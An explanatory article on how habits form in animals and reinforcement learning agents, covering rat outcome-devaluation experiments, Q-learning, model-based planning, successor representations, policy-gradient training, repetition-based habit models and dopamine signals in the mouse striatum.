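# How reinforcement learning forms habits, and why automatic actions can outlast their goals

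## Habits, goals and the test that tells them apart

In the psychology of learning, a habit is a learned action that a situation triggers and that does not adjust to the current value of its outcome. An agent chooses a goal-directed action because of the outcome it expects and how much it currently values that outcome. The two kinds of action can look the same to an observer. Around 1980, psychologists worked out how to tell them apart in rats, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from reward, have since adopted the distinction.

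A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. An experimenter then removes the lever and gives the rat the same pellets followed by an injection that makes it sick, until it refuses to eat them. Then the experimenter returns the lever. A rat that presses to get pellets now has no reason to press. If it still presses as much as before, its pressing no longer depends on how much it values the pellets.

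The rat's situation is the chamber with the lever in it, and its action is pressing the lever. Reinforcement learning uses the terms "state" and "action" where psychologists use "stimulus" and "response", as Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) note in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Reward is the signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour during learning, and here the pellet supplies it. A policy is the rule, stored or computed, that maps a situation to an action, such as "when facing the lever, press". A goal is an outcome that an agent selects its actions to bring about, or one that somebody else means it to bring about. Nobody has set this rat a task, so pellets are its goal only if it presses in order to get them.

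A reward can therefore strengthen an action without being its goal. Pellets could make an animal more likely to press a lever even if the animal had learned nothing about what the lever produces.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation. It has three stages:

1. The rat presses the lever for pellets, for as many sessions as the experimenter has planned.
2. With no lever available, the rat eats pellets and then receives lithium chloride, which causes nausea. In the design that Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, sets out, control animals get the same pellets and the same drug on separate days, so they form no aversion. Some experimenters instead let the rat eat its fill of the food just before the test.
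3. The lever returns, but pressing it delivers nothing. The experimenter counts presses and compares the two groups.

Food is withheld at the last stage so that habitual and goal-directed rats can be told apart. If presses still produced pellets, each press would bring a food that the rat now finds disgusting. This punishment would slow habitual and goal-directed rats alike, because it weakens pressing even in a rat that had no idea beforehand what the lever would bring. Without pellets, the rat has only what it learned earlier, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets bring sickness. It has never experienced the two together, so it must combine them to see that pressing is pointless. All rats, including the controls, press less and less once the food stops, so the evidence is the difference between the groups.

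Sickness might also make a rat sluggish in general. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson that addressed this possibility. Rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then used sickness to turn some rats against the pellet they had worked for and others against the free one. Every rat had been sick and had come to dislike one kind of pellet, but those turned against the pellet they had worked for pressed less than the others. They could do this only if they had learned which pellet the lever produced.

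### Contingency degradation

Another procedure keeps the value of the outcome the same but makes the action unnecessary. Perez and Dickinson give an example from Balleine and Dickinson (1998). Hungry rats pressed a lever for one of two foods, and each press had a one-in-twenty chance of producing food. The experimenters then added free food, which arrived with the same probability in every second without a press. Some rats got the food they had been working for, so pressing now gained them nothing. The others still had to press to get the food they worked for, and they pressed faster than the first group. Presses produced food equally often in both groups, so the difference must come from what the rats had learned about the effect of pressing.

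In a harsher version of the test, the animal loses food by pressing. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes a 1998 experiment by Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith in which rats pressed two levers for pellets until they had earned either 120 or 360 on each. Sugar solution then began to arrive at random, every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still delivered pellets as before. Rats that had earned 120 pellets per lever learned to press the lever that delayed the sugar less often, while those that had earned 360 pressed both at similar rates.

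Keramati and colleagues define a habitual action as one that continues both after its outcome is devalued and after it stops causing that outcome. In the second test, a rat has to learn from experience that the action no longer causes the outcome, so a rat that is slow to stop may be learning slowly rather than acting out of habit. The devaluation test measures behavior before the action has had any new consequences, and most research on habits relies on this test.

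### From the law of effect to Adams's rats

These experiments address a much older dispute. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that came before the reward. The animal doesn't need to remember anything about the reward afterwards. On this view, the rat presses the lever because the lever is there. Clark Hull and other behaviourists built general theories of learning on the same idea. In the 1930s Edward Tolman objected that animals learn what leads to what, and act on the outcome they expect.

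Tolman and his co-workers also used mazes to study the question. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe a plus-shaped one. A rat starts from the south arm and learns to turn right, into the east arm, for food. The experimenter then starts it from the north arm. If the rat has learned where the food is, it turns left, into the east arm, but if it has learned a movement, it turns right, into the west arm. The test distinguishes knowledge of a place from a learned turn, but it does not show whether the rat would still run if it no longer wanted the food. According to Nelson, psychologists argued over the two positions for most of the century without a technique for deciding between them.

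Devaluation was such a technique, and its first results supported Thorndike's view. Perez and Dickinson list three early attempts with lever-pressing rats, from 1974 to 1980, and devaluation did not reduce pressing in any of them. In one, Adams trained rats for five days and then gave them an aversion to the sugar pellets they had been earning. In the test without food, they pressed as much as the controls. They pressed less when pressing produced pellets again, so they had acquired the aversion.

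All three attempts had used an interval schedule, on which a press is rewarded only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra reward. Adams and Dickinson's successful 1981 experiment used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of being rewarded. The schedule evidently mattered, and Adams then asked whether the amount of training did too.

In the main experiment, which he published in 1982, every lever press earned a pellet. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500. Half of each group then acquired an aversion to the pellets, while the other half received harmless saline injections. In a test without food, the averse rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed significantly less than their controls, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as theirs. When the rats were retested with food, the averse rats in both groups pressed less.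 The heavily trained rats had therefore come to dislike the pellets too, but their dislike didn't reduce their pressing until pressing produced pellets again.

Since every press had earned a reward, the 500-reward rats had both pressed more and eaten more. Adams tried to separate these influences in two more experiments. The rats earned their first 50 pellets with one press each, then had to press nine or ten times, on average, for each pellet. The table follows Nelson's description, with press counts calculated from the schedules.

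| Training | Rewards earned | Presses, roughly | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press paid, moderate training | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Every press paid, extended training | 500 | 500 | No |
| Later presses paid one time in nine, over 2 days | 100 | 500 | Yes |
| The same, over 10 days | 100 | 500 | No |
| Later presses paid one time in ten, one further session | 100 | 550 | Yes |
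| The same, nine further sessions | 500 | 4,550 | No |
| Nine sessions of free food with no lever, then presses paid one time in ten | 100, plus the free food | 550 | No |

Repetition alone does not explain these results, because rats that made 500 presses in two days still adjusted to the devaluation, while rats that made the same number over ten days did not. Nelson takes the group with free food as evidence that exposure to the reward is itself part of the cause, because those rats had earned no more than the group that stayed sensitive. But nine sessions separated their two bouts of pressing, and spacing alone had made a difference in the previous experiment. Adams's work establishes that a well-trained action can stop depending on the value of its outcome. It is less clear which aspect of training causes this, and later attempts to reproduce the effect of extended training have had mixed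 results.

In 1985, Anthony Dickinson combined the two traditions. He argued that an association between action and outcome governs behaviour early in training, much as Tolman had supposed, and that a connection between situation and response, of the kind Thorndike described, gradually takes over with further training. Bouton observes that the law of effect therefore explains less than Thorndike intended, since it cannot explain why devaluation ever works, but that it remains a plausible account of how habits form.

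Habitual and goal-directed control can act on the same press. Rats that respond to devaluation usually press less but do not stop altogether. In *Lecture 02*, the philosopher Butterfill (2022) asks students why the pressing falls at all if it is a habit, and why any of it remains if it is goal-directed. He answers that "habitual" properly describes a process that guides an action, and that both a habitual and a goal-directed process can guide the same action at once. Calling an action a habit is then shorthand for saying that the habitual process dominates.

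### What a failed devaluation can mean

The test infers goal-directed action from a difference between groups and habit from the lack of one, which makes habit harder to establish. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues list other reasons an animal might press for food it does not want. It may be confused, may never have learned what the lever produces, or may be trying things out because the food has stopped coming. A small sample can also hide a real difference, as can a long test, because the gap between the groups is often widest at the start and shrinks as the animals stop pressing.

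A person or animal may also keep responding because the outcome is still worth something to them. Adams guarded against this with his rewarded retest, but it is harder to rule out with people. In several experiments, volunteers pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. A volunteer who goes on earning that snack may plan to eat it later. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it a loss. Most of the 107 students they analysed adjusted their behaviour, whether they had trained for one day or three. The devaluation tended to have worked least well on those who seemed habitual. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relationship when they reanalysed two earlier snack experiments, so at least some of the people who seemed habitual in those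 experiments were pursuing something they still wanted.

### Other things that people call habits

An action can be frequent and still be goal-directed, although in everyday speech people call anything they do often a habit. Someone who buys the same newspaper every morning, but would stop if its editor changed, is acting toward a goal. Bouton reports that rats trained to press a lever during short tones still pressed less when the reward pellets lost their value, even after 66 sessions and over a thousand rewarded presses.

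People also call an action a habit if they do it fluently, without thinking about the movements. Watson and colleagues note that researchers disagree too, with health psychologists asking people how automatic a behaviour feels and those who study skill measuring its speed. Smith and Graybiel also list accuracy, uniform movements and fewer pauses at decision points as signs of a well-practised routine, but caution that such measures do not show what controls the behaviour. A fast, smooth press, for example, may still depend entirely on wanting the pellet.

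An action outlasts its goal only when it has become insensitive to its outcome, and "habit" here refers only to that insensitivity. Insensitive actions are often frequent and fluent too, which is why the word covers all three properties in ordinary use, but neither frequency nor fluency is evidence of insensitivity.

### Two ways a goal can change

In the rat experiments, the outcome loses its value and nothing replaces it. A goal can also change because the agent has something else to do. Nelson quotes a participant in a 1979 diary study who meant to get the car out but stopped in the back porch on the way to the garage to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. The porch triggered the old routine even though gardening, which had not become unpleasant, wasn't what the person had set out to do.

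In computer simulations, researchers can make this kind of change directly. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (2024) describes agents that learn to reach the left exit of a maze and are then given the right exit as their goal. The paper treats the switch as a counterpart of devaluation, since going left is now worth less. The agents trained for 40,000 to 320,000 steps before the switch, and those with less training changed their behaviour more readily, as Adams's less-trained rats had.

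Devaluation and a change of task are not quite equivalent tests. After devaluation the chamber looks the same as before, so a rat that only responds to what it sees has no cue to change its behavior. A new task usually comes with a cue the agent can perceive, such as an instruction or a picture of the target. If the agent was trained on both tasks, it may have stored a separate response to each instruction, and it can then switch correctly without working out what either action will achieve.

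## How reinforcement stores the worth of an action

An agent can keep taking an action after its outcome has lost its worth only if the agent has stored something from training that still favours the action. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, the agent stores a number for each action in each situation, called a cached value, which estimates how much reward will follow. The agent usually takes the available action with the highest cached value. It learns these values directly from rewards, without learning to predict what each action leads to, so this is a kind of model-free learning.

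### Learning from prediction errors

The agent repeats four steps:

1. It looks up the cached value of the action it is about to take. This is its prediction.
2. It acts, receives some reward or none, and arrives in a new situation.
3. It adds the reward to the highest cached value available in the new situation, then subtracts its prediction. The result is the prediction error.
4. It adds a fraction of the error to the cached value of the action.

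Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the equations for Q-learning, the standard algorithm of this kind. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

- s is the situation and a is the action the agent takes in it.
- Q(s, a) is the cached value of that action in that situation.
- r is the reward that follows the action.
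- s′ is the next situation, a′ is any action available there, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest cached value among those actions.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward.
- δ is the prediction error.
- α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the agent adds to the cached value.
- The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the one on the left.

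If the action ends the task, no further reward can follow and the term with γ is zero.

This is temporal difference learning, so named because the error compares predictions made at successive times. In the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate it with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes, the commuter is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. A method that learns only from final outcomes can't update the original estimate until the commuter gets home. Temporal difference learning moves it from 30 minutes towards 50 straight away, using the new prediction in place of the outcome.

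The same thing happens when a rat learns to press a lever. In a typical experiment, the rat presses the lever and then goes to a food tray to collect a pellet. Suppose the pellet is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.1, later rewards count in full and all cached values start at zero. On the first trial, the press brings no reward and leads to a situation in which every action still has a value of zero, so there is no error. Going to the tray then brings a reward of 1, and the value of going there rises to 0.1. On the second trial, the press leads to a situation worth 0.1, so the value of pressing rises to 0.01. On the third, it rises to 0.028. With enough trials, both values approach 1.

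The agent has learned the value of pressing from another stored number, the value of going to the tray. Only the last action before the food gets its value directly from the food.

### What a cached value leaves out

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". If a hungry rat likes sugar and grain pellets equally, a lever that produces sugar and a lever that produces grain could both end up with a cached value of 1. If sugar then makes the rat sick, it cannot tell from these values which lever produces sugar. Cached values alone therefore cannot explain the result of Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiment, in which the rats had to connect the lever with one particular food.

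An agent can learn that an outcome has become bad without lowering the value of the action that produces it. In Daw and colleagues' model, a cached-value learner that encounters the devalued food learns that the food is now worth less, but it doesn't use this information when deciding whether to press the lever, because it stores the value of pressing separately. That value changes only when the learner presses the lever and experiences what follows. Similarly, Keramati and colleagues point out that verbal instructions can change what people expect to happen without changing their cached values.

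### A worked example

A simpler version of the lever task shows how long a cached value takes to change. Here the press produces its outcome immediately and ends the trial, so the update becomes:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

After long training, the press has a cached value of 1. The value of the outcome then changes from 1 to −1, perhaps because the pellets now cause disgust.

Suppose the experimenter tests the agent without delivering the outcome. The cached value is still 1, so pressing starts at its old rate. Each press now earns 0, and the value falls by a tenth, to 0.9 after one press, 0.81 after two and 0.9ⁿ after n. It approaches zero but never falls below it. The value would fall in the same way for an agent that still likes pellets, since its presses also earn 0. *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* (Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues, 2018) explains that responding in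 such a test falls only because the reward is missing. The two agents therefore press equally often, much as Adams's averse and control rats did after 500 rewards.

If the experimenter does deliver the new outcome, the first press produces an error of −1 − 1 = −2, and the cached value drops to 0.8. The second produces an error of −1.8, and the value drops to 0.62. The distance between the cached value and −1 starts at 2 and shrinks by a tenth with every press, so after n presses the value is:

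Qₙ = −1 + 2(0.9)ⁿ

| Presses since the change | Cached value, outcome withheld | Cached value, outcome delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −0.30 |

The value first falls below zero after seven presses. If the agent can also do nothing, which is worth zero, and always takes the action with the higher value, it presses seven times and then stops. Daw and colleagues' simulated agents choose with some randomness, favouring actions with higher values. An agent like that would gradually press less often.

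A faster learning rate shortens the delay. At a rate of 0.5, the value is below zero after two presses, while at 0.01 it takes 69 presses. But a fast learner overreacts to chance events. On another drive that Sutton and Barto describe, the commuter gets stuck behind a slow truck, and the drive from the highway exit takes eight minutes longer than predicted. A learning rate of 0.5 would add four minutes to the estimate for that part of the journey, although the truck was probably bad luck.

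The delay is also longer for actions further from the outcome. In the version with a food tray, the first disgusting pellet lowers the value of going to the tray from 1 to 0.8, but the value of pressing stays at 1 because the agent pressed before it tasted the pellet. On the next trial, the value of pressing falls only to 0.98.

Model-free learning explains why habits survive devaluation, but Pauli and colleagues point out that it explains the results of other habit tests less well. Food that arrives without a press can also reward grooming or rearing, so the values of those actions should rise and draw the animal away from the lever. When pressing makes the animal lose food, negative prediction errors should quickly reduce pressing. Habitual animals respond less to both changes than the algorithm predicts. One remedy is to let the learning rate fall as experience stays consistent. If it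 had dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, the agent in the example would need 69 presses to adjust instead of seven. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues propose a more radical change, in which habits form through repetition and involve no stored values.

### Recomputing from a model

A model-based agent works out the value of an action from two stored models. The transition model predicts the situation that each action leads to, and the reward model contains the current worth of each situation or outcome. To choose an action, the agent predicts what will follow and adds up the worth of the results.

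In the lever example, the agent's transition model predicts that a press produces a pellet, and its reward model gives the pellet a worth of 1, so the agent computes a value of 1 for pressing. Once its estimate of the pellet's worth changes to −1, the same calculation gives −1 for pressing. The agent can then stop without pressing again, even if the experimenter withholds the pellets.

Sutton and Barto also compare the two methods in a maze with two choices. From the start, S1, a left turn leads to a junction, S2, and a right turn leads to another junction, S3. Each junction has two boxes beyond it:

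- At S2, the left box holds a reward of 0 and the right box a reward of 4.
- At S3, the left box holds a reward of 2 and the right box a reward of 3.

A well-trained model-free rat has a cached value of 4 for turning left at S1 and 3 for turning right, so it turns left. An experimenter then puts the rat directly into the box that used to hold a reward of 4, where it finds only 1. A model-based rat would change its estimate of that box, compare the routes again and turn right at S1 the next time it started the maze. The model-free rat still has a cached value of 4 for turning left. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, it would have to take the old route twelve times before that value fell below 3.

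A model also helps when the goal is new. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) describe a commuter whose partner asks them to buy toilet paper on the way home. The usual route does not pass the shop, but the commuter's knowledge of the streets is useful for reaching either destination. A planner can use it to find a different route without first learning by trial and error which turns lead to the shop.

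The model-based agent recomputes at once only if its own estimate of the outcome has changed. If its reward model still values the pellets at 1, it too will keep pressing for them. This may matter in animals, because Daw and colleagues report that some devaluation experiments are usually explained this way: an animal has to experience the food in its devalued state before its goal-directed system can learn the new value.

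Planning also takes time and memory, especially when each choice leads to many others, which is one reason to store values instead. An agent can use both methods if it has a rule for choosing between them.

A cached-value learner can avoid some of the delay by learning between actions. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) discusses Dyna, a design in which the agent replays remembered or simulated transitions and updates its values as if it were experiencing them. Its values can match those that planning would produce if it replays enough, but it behaves like an ordinary model-free learner when it has no time for replay.

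### The successor representation

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between cached values and a full model. The agent stores how often it expects to visit each situation in future, given where it is now and how it usually behaves. Visits in the distant future count for less. It keeps the worth of each situation separately, and multiplies the two to get a value:

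V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to situation s′ after starting from s, R(s′) is the reward in s′, and Σ means adding the products for all situations. An agent can keep a similar table for each action and use it to compare actions. It learns the visits with the same kind of prediction error as before, but the error is now about where it ends up instead of how much reward it gets. This takes more storage than a single value for each situation because, as Russek and colleagues point out, the number of entries in M is the square of the number of situations. A maze with 100 locations requires 10,000 entries.

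When a reward changes, the agent needs to update only one entry in R, and the next calculation updates every value that depends on it. A change of route puts many entries in M out of date, and the agent can correct most of them only by travelling from the affected situations again.

Sutton and Barto's maze can show the difference. Suppose the agent has learned to turn left at the start (S1) and right at either junction. An experimenter then places it where the maze has changed, lets it discover that one change, and returns it to the start. Whichever change it discovers, its best response is to turn right at S1.

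| What has changed | Cached action values | Successor representation | Model-based control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box worth 4 is now worth 1 | Turns left | Turns right | Turns right |
| The box worth 2 is now worth 10 | Turns left | Turns left | Turns right |
| A barrier blocks the right turn at S2 | Turns left | Turns left | Turns right |

The successor representation fails in the second row because the agent always turned right at S3, so the representation predicts zero visits to the box on the left. Multiplying the new reward of 10 by zero leaves the value of the route unchanged. Even when the agent adapts to a changed reward, its new values assume that it will keep its old policy. Carvalho and colleagues describe these values as a good first guess.

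Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of Tolman's maze experiments. In one, the agent explored a maze at random and then learned that one location contained a reward by being there. Back at the start, it could immediately find the shortest path to the reward. In another, the agent learned to reach a reward and then encountered a barrier across the path, but only from the location next to the barrier. When it returned to the start, it headed for the barrier again. Changing the learning rate or other parameters did not fix this, because the agent had learned nothing new about the locations on the way.

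People may use a successor representation. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, gave 520 people an online task in which they learned the best path through ten situations. They then discovered changes in the later situations and had to choose again from the start. Neither cached values, standard model-based control nor a mixture of the two could explain their choices. Musial and colleagues think participants probably used a form of successor representation, with predictions resembling those of an agent that moves at random. But a model-based strategy that learns faster about rewards than about routes could also explain the results.

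The researchers had expected high-risk drinkers to rely more on this strategy than low-risk drinkers, but found no such difference. In a virtual bar, both groups seemed to rely less on this strategy and more on model-free control than they did in a virtual apartment.

### Training a policy directly

An agent doesn't have to store values in order to act. Sutton and Barto's rat could simply store a policy, "left at S1, right at S2". Policy-gradient methods learn a policy of this kind by changing the numbers that determine how likely each action is. In a neural network, these numbers are the weights. REINFORCE, a classic method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes the following change after an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task:

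θ ← θ + αG ∇ ln π(A | S, θ)

θ stands for the weights, and π(A | S, θ) is the probability that a policy with those weights takes action A in situation S. G is the return, the total reward from that action to the end of the episode. The symbol ∇ ln π stands for the direction in which to change the weights so that the action becomes more likely most quickly, and α sets the size of the change. A positive return makes the action more likely in that situation, and a negative return makes it less likely.

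A simple policy can have a single weight, h, and press the lever with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). If h is 0, the agent presses half the time. When α is 0.1, one press with a return of 1 raises h to 0.05 and the probability of pressing to about 51.2 per cent. After many rewarded presses, the probability approaches 100 per cent. The weight stores only a tendency to press, with no record of the pellets or their worth.

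Training uses reward to change the policy's weights, but reward is not part of the policy itself. Once training ends and the designer fixes the weights, the policy needs only a description of the situation to produce an action. Some methods also train a value function to help improve the policy, but Sutton and Barto point out that the agent does not need to consult it when choosing an action. The finished policy can run on a computer without calculating rewards. Researchers disagree about whether training could still produce an agent that seeks reward, but such an agent would have to do so without receiving a reward signal as it runs.

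If the designer now edits the reward function so that each pellet counts as −1, the finished policy still presses as often as before. It keeps pressing even when the disgusting pellets arrive. The cached-value learner in the earlier example would stop after seven of them because it was still learning, but the finished policy has fixed weights, so it does not update however many pellets it receives.

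Training has to resume before the new reward can have any effect, and the effect may be small at first. In the one-weight policy, the closer pressing is to certain, the less a single press changes its probability. If the policy presses 95 per cent of the time, a press with a return of −1 lowers h by only 0.005, which reduces the probability of pressing by about 0.02 percentage points. The first rewarded press had raised it by more than one percentage point.

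A designer can avoid retraining by making the goal an input to the policy. The policy then chooses an action based on both the situation and the goal, so a new goal can change the action immediately without changing the weights.

Successor features, an extension of the successor representation, are one way to do this. The agent learns which features of the world each of its policies will lead to, and its task is given as a list of how much each feature is worth. In an example from Carvalho and colleagues, a robot can open a fridge, where it expects to find an apple and milk, or a drawer, where it expects a knife and fork. If the task changes from getting a fork to getting milk, the robot multiplies its stored predictions by the new list and opens the fridge.

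The robot can switch because it has already learned what opening the fridge leads to. If it had learned only to open the drawer, it could compute that the drawer was useless for getting milk, but it would have no stored alternative to choose. An ordinary policy that takes a goal as input might also fail to respond to a new goal if the goal was the same in every training episode, because it could have earned full reward while ignoring that input.

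## How repetition ties an action to a situation

Cached-value and policy-gradient methods both use reward to strengthen an action. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose that repetition is enough. In their computer model, each time an agent takes an action in a situation, the link between the two strengthens, whatever happens next. Under Thorndike's law of effect, only a reward could strengthen that link.

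### Learning from the action itself

The agent stores a habit strength, H(s, a), for each action in each situation. It works as a prediction of whether the agent will take that action there. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, sets out the rule for updating it. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

δₕ = A − H(s, a)

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + αₕδₕ

- A is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for every other action it could have taken.
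- δₕ is the action prediction error, the difference between what the agent did and how strongly it predicted doing it.
- αₕ is the learning rate for habits.

The rule has the same form as the one for cached values, with the action in place of the reward. Habit strength rises quickly at first and levels off as it approaches 1. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, use the same rule with a learning rate of 0.04, so an action gets halfway to full strength after 17 repetitions in a row. They note that Miller and colleagues used much lower rates, such as 0.001, at which getting halfway would take 693 repetitions.

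Suppose that pressing a lever has a cached value of 1 and a habit strength of 0.9, and that both change at a learning rate of 0.1. After ten more trials, they would be as follows:

| What happens on all ten trials | Cached value | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|
| The rat presses and gets a pellet it likes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The rat presses and gets nothing | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| The rat presses and gets a pellet that disgusts it | −0.30 | 0.97 |
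| The rat does something else | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Habit strength depends only on whether the rat presses, unlike the cached value, which depends on what follows a press. Disgusting pellets therefore cannot weaken the habit directly, however many the rat gets. The habit weakens only if the rat does something else in the same situation, and some other process has to make it do so.

### How reward decides what becomes a habit

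In the model, that other process is goal-directed control, which accounts for most choices at first. If it keeps choosing the same action in the same situation, the habit strength of that action grows until the habit can produce it too. Miller and colleagues describe this as behaviour being "passed on" from one system to the other. Reward therefore affects which habits form only by influencing what the agent does.

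Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, simulated an agent that had only habit strengths and had to choose left or right depending on a sound. It could not learn the task, because it began by choosing at random and had no other pattern to repeat. When they added the same habit process to an agent that learned from reward, the combined agent learned faster than one that learned from reward alone.

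Miller and colleagues' model combines the two influences on each action. Without its scaling constants, the formula is:

D(a) = wH(a) + (1 − w)Q(a)

D is the overall drive towards the action, Q is its goal-directed value, and w is the weight on habit, between 0 and 1. Suppose that after extended training, pressing has a habit strength of 0.95 and doing nothing has 0.05. The pellets then become disgusting, and the goal-directed values correctly change to −1 for pressing and 0 for doing nothing. Pressing still has the higher drive if w is above about 0.53, so the agent can keep pressing even though it already has the information that pressing is a mistake.

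Habits of this kind reinforce themselves, since performing an action makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Collingwood points out that models of them therefore need a low learning rate. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a rate above 0.15 made agents insensitive to devaluation after only 40 trials, so the difference between moderate and extended training disappeared.

The same feature delays adjustment when rewards change. Miller and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between action A, which was rewarded half the time, and action B, which never was. After 1,000 trials, they swapped the rewards. The agent's goal-directed value for B soon exceeded its value for A, but its habit strength for B overtook that for A only once it had been choosing B consistently, long after the swap.

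### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that a habit can survive devaluation in a test without food. Their predictions differ when the animal keeps experiencing the consequences. Cached values do not easily explain why heavily trained rats kept pressing a lever that delayed their sugar. If habits come from repetition, the rats should adjust slowly, because every press helps maintain the habit.

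The accounts also differ for actions that yield equal rewards. An agent might choose one action ten times as often as another in the same situation and get the same average reward per attempt from each. The two actions would have equal cached values, but their habit strengths would be about 0.91 and 0.09.

People can form links between stimuli and responses without any reward. *The Law of Recency* reports experiments in which they did so, and attributes this to people retrieving the response they made when they last saw the stimulus. This supports learning by repetition, although retrieving one recent episode is different from gradually strengthening a link over hundreds of repetitions. The experiments did not vary reward, so they do not show whether it would have had an additional effect. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also found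 that people tended to repeat actions, and that this tendency did not depend directly on past rewards. Goal-directed control had less influence as people repeated their actions.

### Action prediction errors in the mouse brain

Neuroscientists have long linked dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, to reward prediction errors. Many dopamine neurons send signals to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. In *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, Rafal Bogacz proposed that some of these neurons signal the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one. Greenstreet and colleagues looked for this signal in mice.

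A thirsty mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, which triggered a burst of overlapping tones. It then had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Greenstreet and colleagues measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose after rewards and dipped when a reward did not arrive. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it barely responded to reward.

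A signal that accompanies movement could simply be a movement signal. Several results suggest that this one also reflected how predictable the movement was:

- The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not account for the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.
- When white noise replaced one of the familiar sounds, the same movement produced a larger signal. The response to the cue in the ventral striatum became smaller, as one would expect if the new sound predicted less reward.
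- Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it.

The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain, as the mouse left the central port on trials where the sound called for the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. The light did not make them more likely to choose it on the same trial, so it seems to have changed what they learned. The light had no effect when delivered at the time of the outcome, and mice did not come to prefer places where they received it, which suggests they did not experience it as a reward.

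Mice learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance when the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum were destroyed before training. Silencing cells in the tail did not significantly affect choices early in training, but the effect grew once mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that the tail takes over a response that another system has already learned.

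Collingwood reanalysed the recordings from six of the mice. In all six, models based on action prediction errors fitted the dopamine signal better than models based on reward or on movement alone. But the comparison covers only the models Collingwood tested, and none of them reproduced the signal completely.

Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as air puffs. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in their own mice, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in two other parts of the striatum also tracked something other than reward, namely errors in rats' predictions of neutral cues.

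Greenstreet and colleagues present insensitivity to devaluation as a property of models that learn from action prediction errors, but their experiments do not show it in mice. A mouse might need the tail of its striatum to connect a sound with a direction, and still stop going that way when it was no longer thirsty. They also cite research on the equivalent region in primates, where such associations last more than 100 days without reinforcement. That persistence is compatible with habitual or goal-directed control, because a goal-directed agent also needs to remember which response goes with which stimulus.

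### Recognising a situation

In the formulas above, the situation s is given, but an agent has to work out whether it has been in that situation before. No two moments are identical, so any habit depends on the agent treating some differences as unimportant.

A model can divide a situation into cues and give each a weight, so that the strength of a habit is the sum of the weights of the cues present. Collingwood's model uses the fading traces of recent events as cues. Suppose a rat has always pressed the same lever in the same chamber, and the lever and the chamber contribute equally to a full habit strength of 1, so each has a weight of 0.5. When the rat finds that lever in a new chamber, its habit of pressing already has a strength of 0.5, although it has never pressed a lever there.

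In Greenstreet and colleagues' white-noise test, only the sound changed. The mice made more mistakes and the dopamine signal grew, so much of the prediction must have come from the sound rather than the ports.

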